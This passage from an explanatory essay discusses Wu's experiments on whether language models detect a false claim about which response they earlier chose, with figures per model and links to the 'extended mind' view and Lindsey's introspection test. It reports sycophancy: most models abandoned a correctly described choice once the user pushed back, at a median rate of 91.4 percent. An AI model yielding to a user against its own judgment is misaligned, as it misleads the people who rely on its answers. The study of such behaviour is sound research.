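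Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent. In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive," but after the false claim it praised the same response as focused and clear.

Wu then had the models give only a label in the first turn, without reasons. Four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still rejected it almost every time, and one model did better than before. Wu concludes that some models detect the misattribution by matching it against the text of their earlier answer, while others check the context more thoroughly.

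The result for DeepSeek-R1 supports the reading view, since the model's grasp of its choice depended heavily on how much it had written about it. If an internal state from the moment of choosing had informed the second answer, leaving out the reasons should have mattered less. However, a model that writes no reasons may also form a less definite preference. Wu found that models were more likely to accept the false claim when their preference was weak. (Wu counted a preference as weak if it went against the choice of human raters, which is a rough measure.)

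Missing information can't explain DeepSeek-R1's failure either. The label alone showed which response it had chosen, and other models used the label successfully. So to know what it did, a model has to both read back the record and give it more weight than what the user says. The finding is also a problem for the extended view. Otto's notebook belongs to his mind partly because he trusts it, and a model that sets aside its own earlier choice because a user contradicts it isn't treating that choice as memory.

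Some models may have known which response they chose and gone along with the user anyway. In another condition, Wu's message described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median rate of giving in across thirteen models was 91.4 percent, and those that gave in included models that had reliably corrected the false claim. Agreement with the user is therefore weak evidence of what a model can tell about its own output. This problem affects Lindsey's test less because Lindsey asked the model the same question about the forced word with and without the injection, so a general tendency to agree can't explain why its answers differed.
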